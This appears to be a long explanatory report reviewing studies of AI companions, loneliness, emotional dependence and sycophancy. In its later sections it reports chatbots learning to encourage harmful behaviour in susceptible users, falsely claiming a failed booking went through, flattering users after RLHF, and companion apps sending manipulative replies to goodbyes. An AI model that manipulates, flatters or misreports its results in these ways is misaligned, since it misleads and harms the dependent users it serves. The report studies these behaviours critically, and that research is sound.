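Checking by hand also shows how often a classifier can mislabel messages. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a model flagged 250 pairs of messages from a companion app as expressing loneliness, and human raters confirmed 221 of them, or 88%. Correcting for the errors lowered the share of conversations that contained loneliness from 5.6% to 4.9%. The raters didn't check for pairs the model might have missed, so the correction could not have raised the share.

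### OpenAI's figures

Bengio and colleagues rely on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. About 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Separately, about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania.

Such small percentages can still describe a lot of people. At 700 million weekly users, the base that Bengio and colleagues use, they come to:

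0.15% × 700 million = 1.05 million people with possible heightened attachment

0.07% × 700 million = 490,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

Bengio and colleagues give the total for possible psychiatric emergencies (490,000) but not for possible heightened attachment (0.15% of users), so it is easy to match the 490,000 to the 0.15% by mistake. That would understate the number of people with possible heightened attachment by more than half and mislabel possible psychiatric emergencies as attachment to a chatbot.

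Both totals depend on the number of weekly users. At a billion, the same rates would give 1.5 million and 700,000. But the rates may have changed since October 2025, partly because OpenAI has altered its models, so applying them to a more recent user count could give wrong totals.

Most messages from the 0.15% of users flagged for attachment were probably about something else. If these users sent as many messages per person as everyone else, they would account for 0.15% of all messages. Only 0.03% of all messages showed signs of attachment, so about one in five of theirs would have done so. If they sent five times as many messages as other people, which is plausible for heavy users, the proportion would drop to one in 25.

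A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a longer period. Suppose the number stays at 1.05 million every week. If these are always the same people, the total for the year is 1.05 million, and most of them have a lasting attachment. If new people replace a tenth of the group each week, the total is about 6.4 million, and many of them are attached for only weeks. The weekly figure is consistent with both cases, although the difference between them matters a good deal for assessing dependence.

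The 0.15% figure could overestimate or underestimate dependence on ChatGPT, because users can be attached without being dependent, and dependent users may write messages that look ordinary. It doesn't measure dependence on Replika or Character.AI, whose users are more likely to have come for an emotional relationship.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

Even if everyone agreed on what to look for, counting something this rare would be difficult. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) have the condition, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging just 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are hypothetical, and they would be impressive for a judgement about people's emotions.

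The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 998,500 people who don't have the condition, which is about 1,000 people. Only 57% of the about 2,350 people flagged have the condition. An analyst who counted the flags would report a rate of 0.235%, more than 50% higher than the true rate.

The trouble comes from the condition's rarity, not from a bad detector. When almost everyone is unaffected, even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms relative to the few real cases. If 50,000 of the million users had the condition, the same detector would find 45,000 of them and raise about 950 false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be correct.

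Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a company's detector flags 0.15% of users. With the error rates above, the true share would be about 0.056%, or 390,000 people out of 700 million. If the detector raised no false alarms but missed half of the true cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.1 million people. The same published percentage is therefore compatible with two numbers that differ more than fivefold.

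The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate, because staff can read a sample of the flagged conversations and identify the mistakes. Missed cases take much more work to find. In the first example, the detector missed 150 people among nearly 998,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer picking unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 6,650 people, on average, to find one missed case.

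## Does using a companion make people lonelier or more dependent?

A conversation with a companion often eases loneliness for a while, but the evidence over longer periods is less encouraging. In the largest trial so far, people who had a personal conversation with a chatbot every day for a month ended up lonelier, on average, than people who carried on as normal. There is weaker evidence that companions cause emotional dependence. Heavy users show more signs of it, but experiments lasting three to five weeks mostly haven't produced it. Much of this research came out after Bengio and colleagues finished their report.

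### Following users for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. In both surveys, users reported how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for company, how much they confided in them and how well their lives were going. In the second, they also reported how much time they spent with other people in person.

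Most people's chatbot use changed little over the year. Those who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so a year later, and they also tended to confide in them more and use them more for company. Of the 439 participants, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and lighter users were more likely to stop.

Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. On an imaginary 100-point loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points. The examples below use this scale.

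At the second survey, people who were one standard deviation above average in how intensively they used chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others scored about 0.14 higher on well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through lost company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

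That is less than half a point on a 100-point scale. A further difference of 0.06 remained after Zhang and colleagues accounted for time spent with other people, but chance could explain it.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, which then lowers well-being. But chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all come from the same survey, so the same numbers would appear if unhappy people withdrew from their friends and then turned to Character.AI. They did account for how people felt a year earlier, which helps, but a person's life can change a lot in a year. The safest reading is that heavy users tend to remain heavy users and are slightly worse off than other users.

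For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed over 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year. The repeated surveys made them better able to check whether a change in chatbot use came before or after a change in loneliness.

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Lonely people may well turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result, but the evidence for each half of that cycle comes from a different measure. Folk and Dunn urged caution because their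 analyses were exploratory, meaning that they had not committed in advance to one test. They checked two measures in two directions, so some of the results could be flukes.

The longest study of dependence-like problems is much smaller. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. One group had talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the other had used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent.

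A year later, Suh and colleagues asked the same people about problematic use, which they define as use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People who had earlier reported strong motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or getting things done, scored higher. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and using it to manage feelings or cope with difficulties explained the most.

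This fits the argument that counting hours is a poor way to find people in trouble. But the measures of emotional and problematic use overlap. The original scale for problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to what Suh and colleagues mean by emotional use, so some correlation was inevitable. They also left out two items from that scale, distress when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. Those are arguably the clearest signs of dependence among the scale's items. They also measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the beginning.

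### Trials that gave people a chatbot

The best evidence that companions help comes from a series of experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, participants talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing, and reported how lonely they felt before and after. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Participants had expected the companion to help less than it did.

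De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the relief would wear off. They asked people to talk to a companion every day for a week, for 15 minutes at a time according to Knowledge at Wharton, and the conversations kept reducing loneliness. In another experiment, they compared three kinds of chatbot. The one with almost no abilities had no effect, the helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and the warm, empathetic one had the largest. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief better than the quality of the chatbot's answers.

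These results are good evidence of short-term relief, but they can't show whether it would last for months. Also, for most people, the alternative to a chatbot isn't talking to a stranger on the internet.

A trial at the University of British Columbia used a more demanding comparison. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, a lonely time for many people, and randomly assigned each of them a daily task for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, others messaged a supportive chatbot, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with a fellow student and about 2% with either the chatbot or the journal.

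Li's explanation is that a chatbot gives its user no chance to give something back, but there are other possible explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face before they began texting, and that the chatbot may not have remembered one day's conversation the next. A fellow student may also become someone to have lunch with. That is a real advantage of people over chatbots, but it means the conversations themselves may not have caused the gap. Someone alone at three in the morning may have nobody to text, so for them the journal is the more relevant comparison, and it did as well as the chatbot.

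In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 people who finished filled in four surveys, including a 20-item loneliness questionnaire and one about their social lives. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

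The one difference was that, after one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, scoring about 1.95 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the word-game group. This difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. It could mean that the chatbot made people more interested in conversation, which would be good, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

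The trial found no detectable difference, but a trial this size would often miss a small one. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, or 9 points on the 100-point scale. The result makes it unlikely that three weeks of Replika has a dramatic effect on the average adult, but it doesn't rule out the small effects that larger studies have reported.

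In the largest of those studies, a French one titled *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 adults, half in each group, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, so the result doesn't rest only on how people said they felt.

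This is the strongest evidence that talking to chatbots can make people lonelier. Fréget and colleagues registered their plan before the experiment, their sample was huge, and they are independent of the groups behind much of the other research. (Dunn is an author of both the year-long survey and the trial with students, and several people worked on both the Character.AI study and the Stanford trial described below.)

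Even so, the harm may have been small. By the same calculation as for Guingrich and Graziano's trial, a trial with 12,365 people could usually detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, or one point on the 100-point scale.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the chatbot. The control group did nothing new, whereas the others had to talk about their personal lives every day for a month. Fréget suggested to Fortune that such conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, writing about their troubles in a diary every night might have had a similar effect, which a third group keeping a diary would have helped to test. The one-sentence journal in Li's trial is too short to serve as that comparison.

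### A trial that took chatbots away

As more people use AI, it gets harder to find volunteers who have never tried it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, therefore studied what happens when existing users stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

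Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 2 points. The result is barely statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about 0.19 standard deviations. The group without AI also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break did not detectably improve people's mood or general well-being.

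These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that AI replaces small everyday requests for help. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ring their mother. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned asking people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can leave someone a little more alone even if it doesn't act like a friend or partner.

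The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who lasted two weeks without AI earned a bonus of $80, against less than $6 for the one-day group. Completing a challenge and being paid for it may have led people to describe their lives more cheerfully, but that would probably have raised their mood scores too, and those didn't rise. About 19% of the two-week participants who finished broke the rules at some point, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. More importantly for the question of dependence, only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which would have excluded anyone who couldn't bear to be without a chatbot.

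### Do people become dependent?

Bengio and colleagues relied most on a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab for their concerns about heavy use. In it, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its definition of emotional dependence from the questionnaire they used to measure it.

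In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, with more problematic use. This correlation is worrying, but people who were already struggling may have talked more.

Guingrich and Graziano, who reviewed the trial, also stress that its effects were small, with coefficients of 0.06 or less in either direction. Across all groups, people became very slightly less lonely and very slightly less sociable over the four weeks. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the time of year or anything else that happened that month.

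Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reported that voice was associated with better well-being than text after adjusting for how long people talked. This finding falls somewhere between an experimental result and a correlation. People were randomly assigned to voice or text, but the assignment may have changed how long they talked, so adjusting for that time partly undoes the randomisation. Suppose that voice has no effect on well-being but encourages people to talk for longer. Someone who uses voice for 20 minutes a day is then fairly ordinary, while someone who types for 20 minutes is unusually keen, and perhaps unusually lonely. Comparing the two makes voice look beneficial even though it has no effect.

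Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside experiments. They ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million conversations and compared very heavy users of voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality, though most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

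That last finding makes the trials less reassuring about dependence than they might seem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a heightened attachment in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two of them, and the attachment could severely harm them without noticeably changing the trial's average.

Guingrich and Graziano tried to test whether Replika is habit-forming. Four weeks after their trial, they asked people whether they had kept up their daily task, which was using Replika in one group and playing word games in the other. Of the 65 who replied in each group, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika after the trial and 40 (62%) had kept playing word games. By the time they were asked, six were still using Replika and 26 were still playing.

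Most people can easily do without a companion that a researcher has asked them to use. But Wordle is a demanding comparison, because it gives people a reason to return every morning. Continuing to use something also isn't the same as depending on it. Someone who has played Wordle over breakfast for years would probably cope if it disappeared, but one of those six Replika users might not.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the four-week ChatGPT trial. After daily conversations on personal topics, participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from other people towards AI. Conversations on impersonal topics did not have this effect.

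They found something similar in separate experiments with ordinary volunteers. Participants said whether they wanted to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally wanted a person. This is a plausible first step toward dependence, but it isn't dependence itself, and what people say they would choose may differ from what they do when they are upset.

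Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) that a chatbot that flatters people can also, over time, make interacting with other people seem like harder work. But participants in the five-week experiment that preceded the study by Suh and colleagues reported liking time with other people more as the weeks went on. It is too early to say which result is typical.

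### Why the results conflict

| Study | People with access to a chatbot | Comparison | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One conversation with a companion | Talking to a person, watching videos or doing nothing | One session | Fell about as much as after talking to a person |
| UBC News | Daily messages to a supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student or writing a sentence | 2 weeks | No better than writing a sentence |
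| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika for 10 minutes a day | Word games | 3 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | A personal conversation every day | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT as usual after one day off | No AI assistants | 2 weeks | Higher than in the group without AI |

Some of the disagreement goes away once the studies are set side by side, because they didn't ask the same question.

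The most important difference between the studies is when they measured loneliness. Suppose a man's loneliness is usually 50 out of 100, and a conversation with his companion lowers it by 10 points for two hours. But he has these conversations on evenings when he used to ring his sister, and without those calls his usual level rises to 53 over a month. He will score 43 if a researcher asks him just after a conversation, which will make the app seem to work very well, but 53 on an ordinary afternoon, which will make it seem to have harmed him. On a day with one conversation, his loneliness averages about 51.8 over 16 waking hours, so he is slightly worse off overall even though each conversation made him feel better.

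De Freitas and colleagues measured the first kind of effect, and Fréget and colleagues came closer to measuring the second, so both may be right. The difference between the two effects would also explain why so many users sincerely say their companion helps. They notice the relief after each conversation, but a change of three points over a month is hard to notice and harder to trace to its cause.

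What a chatbot is compared with matters almost as much. It did well compared with YouTube but badly compared with a fellow student. Some studies have no comparison. In a New York pilot programme mentioned in Osmonbekov's article, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. People often join such programmes when they are at their loneliest, and many would have felt better a few months later without the chatbot.

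Whether people chose to use a chatbot may also matter. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated support from an AI more highly than support from a person only if they had asked for the AI. Fréget and colleagues asked participants to talk to a chatbot whether or not they wanted to, so their trial may exaggerate the harm to people who seek one out. It could also understate that harm, because people who seek out a companion tend to use it for longer than a month and may have fewer friends to support them. Researchers can't settle this by assigning people to groups, because they can't control who wants a chatbot.

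In surveys, people choose how much they use chatbots, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness leads some people to use them. This self-selection can't explain the French result or Zhao and colleagues' result, because both come from randomised trials.

People who drop out can distort even a randomised trial. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of the two-week group had left by the final survey, but 26% of the one-day group had, perhaps because they had less money to wait for. Suppose that going without AI had no effect and that loneliness didn't change on average in either group. If the 82 people who left the one-day group happened to be those whose lives were going well, and had become 6 points less lonely, the 237 who remained would have become about 2 points lonelier:

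82 × 6 ÷ 237 ≈ 2.1

The researchers would then see a gap of about 2 points that had nothing to do with AI, as large as the effect they reported. For that to happen, the people who left would have to differ fairly substantially from those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could have inflated it.

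The Character.AI study lost far more participants, with 63% of the original group missing from the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected some of their analyses for this, and the correction indicated that the people who came back were more engaged with chatbots than similar people who didn't. It is not known why the others dropped out. Some may have made friends and lost interest in chatbots, while others may have been too unhappy to fill in a survey.

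### Which users fare worse?

People with few friends are the most likely candidates for harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who went to AI companions for emotional support had lower well-being. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonely at the start of a four-week trial tended to have worse outcomes at the end. Neither finding shows that chatbots do more harm to lonely people than to anyone else, since people who are lonely one month are often still lonely the next.

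In a survey of 404 companion users by Liu and colleagues, a statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use all helped to predict loneliness. Time spent with the chatbot did not predict it directly. Bengio and colleagues cite this survey for a link between heavy use and loneliness, but it is better evidence that the user's circumstances matter.

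Two studies looked for vulnerable groups and didn't find them. Guingrich and Graziano split their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31, who had more mental health conditions, more loneliness and lower self-esteem, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups did not differ in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. Suh and colleagues tested nine personal characteristics, including loneliness, impulsivity and mental health, and only age reliably predicted problematic use a year later. Both studies were too small to rule out much. A study of 114 people will often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.26, and few personality traits correlate with everyday outcomes much more strongly than that.

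Seeing the chatbot as humanlike may matter too. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who attributed more feelings and consciousness to Replika also said it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. But they scored no better on the detailed questionnaire about their social lives. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among people who attributed mental states to word games, so some people may just give higher answers to such questions. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, though the dependence could easily have led to the trust.

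Zhao and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they compared how a randomised break from ChatGPT affected different kinds of user. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break, while the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. Chatbots may take a long time to replace contact with other people, in which case a trial of three or four weeks with new users would miss most of the harm. However, this is one result from one trial, and people who opened accounts early probably differ in other ways from those who joined later.

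This evidence is of limited use for understanding the effects on children. The trials recruited university students or other adults, many of the latter through online research panels. A companion could harm a 13-year-old still learning to make friends more easily than a 35-year-old who already has some, but the 13-year-old could also drop it for something else within two weeks. No trial here included enough people of that age to tell.

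## What makes people become attached to a chatbot?

People become attached to chatbots much as they become attached to one another. They seek comfort when they are upset, feel better, and return to the same source next time. Chatbots suit this process because they are always available, write like people, respond warmly when users confide in them, and can later bring up what they were told. Training on human approval also tends to make them agreeable, which sometimes makes them less accurate. Companies that profit from continued use have a motive to keep chatbots agreeable, though there is little direct evidence of what the companies intend.

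### How attachment builds up

Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, holds that people in distress seek out whoever has proved reliable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* applies the theory to chatbots and argues that they combine qualities people usually find separately. A pet, for example, is nearly always available but can't discuss a bad day, and a friend who can isn't always available.

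Callum, an invented user, is a 26-year-old nurse who has just moved to a new city. He gets home from a bad shift at one in the morning and describes it to a companion app. A sympathetic reply arrives within seconds, and he feels better. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users for *Interpersonalized Affordances* and heard several similar accounts. One person used a companion at 2 a.m. to talk about worries that felt too repetitive to take to friends.

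Knowing that he is talking to software protects Callum less than one might expect. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells the story and explains what makes a machine feel like a social partner. The machine has to give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and seem like the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. A chatbot meets both conditions, but a phone doesn't meet the second, however many hours people spend on it.

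A single notice that "this is AI" may therefore not prevent attachment, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. A human-sounding voice could strengthen the impression, although the four-week ChatGPT trial found that voice had no significant effect on dependence.

In his second week with the app, Callum confides that he froze during an emergency and may be in the wrong job. He hasn't told his colleagues. People tend to disclose more to a computer than to a person, partly because they fear judgement less, according to *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*. The chatbot's reply is kind and ends with a question, so he goes on. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop in which affirming replies encourage people to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it.

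A month-long British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, offers some experimental support for this step. Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 participants to discuss either personal or political topics with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. On a 100-point scale of reliance, the personal group scored about 7 points higher in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Part of the gap probably arose because the scale counted acting on the chatbot's advice, and people who discuss their own problems get more advice they can act on. This explains less easily why the gap grew.

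By the third week, the app is asking Callum how his assessment went. Their separate chats have begun to feel like one relationship, and he would have to start again if he switched to a rival app. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had had romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. One of them took it as a sign that her companion genuinely cared about her when it remembered a detail.

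But memory had surprisingly little effect in the British trial. Participants whose chatbot could access their earlier conversations noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. They saw it as slightly more of a friend but found it no more engaging or likeable, and most other effects were too small to detect. One possible reason is that a warm manner creates an impression of memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no stored history, those with a warmer model thought it more personalised. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little for a shared history to matter.

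Over the next few weeks, Callum comes to rely on the app without receiving a single reply that a decent friend would be ashamed of. When he is too tired for the pub quiz with his colleagues, the reply is that rest matters. When his sister is short with him on the phone, the reply takes his side. He talks to the app first after every shift, and by the time he has finished he no longer feels much need to ring anyone. Suppose that at the start he contacted a friend after four bad shifts in five, and that each evening with the app makes this 3% less likely than it was before. After 20 evenings the chance is:

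0.8 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.44

He now contacts a friend after fewer than half of his bad shifts, although no single evening made a noticeable difference. A friend might have pointed out that he had missed four quizzes in a row. A developer who checked the app's replies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The numbers are made up, and many people's use follows a different pattern. Some of Eom and Renner's interviewees used their companions more over time, but others settled into a steady habit or gradually stopped. Callum might make friends at work and lose interest in the app by Christmas.

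### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The British trial also suggests why people might keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less than they once did. The researchers used a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to adjust how strongly the model behaved as if it sought a relationship. Each participant got one of five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

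At the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on each measure. Psychologists distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and in addiction a person can want something without liking it. The effects in this study were far milder than addiction, and the warmer models had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or social lives.

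The researchers reported that 23% of participants showed signals of dependency, meaning that their wanting rose over the month while their liking fell. That figure means little by itself, because about 25% of people would show this pattern if each measure rose or fell by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Roughly one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one.

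People became most attached to the moderately warm model, and the warmest one put some of them off.

### Why chatbots tend to agree with people

The reply that took Callum's side against his sister may partly result from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people choose between pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the chatbot's replies during training. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of such comparisons found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Raters can produce this pattern without wanting flattery, as long as agreement sways some of their close choices.

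Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that two replies are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and that raters choose that one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, full training changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing like this:

new odds = old odds × (55 ÷ 45)^(1/β)

Here β measures how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, so a smaller β lets its behaviour change more. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot used to agree half the time, its odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it now agrees 88% of the time.

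*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that in real training, researchers often can't tell whether the reward model, the training algorithm or the combination of the two increased sycophancy. Some sycophancy may also come from the human writing that models learn from, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

Raters usually judge a single conversation, which makes the problem worse because a warm manner appeals most at first. If the British trial is a guide, their ratings will overstate how much people enjoy that manner a month later.

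### Does warmth make a chatbot less reliable?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested the effect of warmth directly. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, making the style warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

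The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are safer to quote.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to be cold and direct. Those models made about as many mistakes as before, or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra mistakes. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it, so companions whose personality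 comes only from written instructions may be somewhat less prone to these mistakes.

Companion chatbots are likely to have users who are sad and hold a mistaken belief. But these tests mainly used single questions with checkable answers, and nobody can mark a reply about Callum's sister right or wrong in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirmed users too readily when they asked for personal advice.

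### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings over several rounds.

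In one setting, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Some gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from personal details in the conversation and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain about one in which the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior.

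Williams and colleagues gave the susceptible users traits implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result also held with other traits. This is worrying for companions because, if dependent users are more likely to reward harmful replies, this kind of training could make a chatbot especially harmful to the people who rely on it most.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to falsely claim that the booking had gone through. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, yet it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

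The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. It is still a good reason to avoid training on raw user ratings.

Neither this study nor the one on warmth trained a model released after 2024, so it is unclear whether the leading chatbots of late 2026 behave the same way. A more capable model might be better at disagreeing kindly, but it might also be better at detecting who wants flattery. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from the team behind the British trial, who scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between a neutral setting and the moderately warm one that people in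 the trial became most attached to. However, these scores measure a model's manner, and a warm model isn't necessarily manipulative.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some apps send messages that make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps, said goodbye in each conversation and recorded the reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user's arm.

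| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

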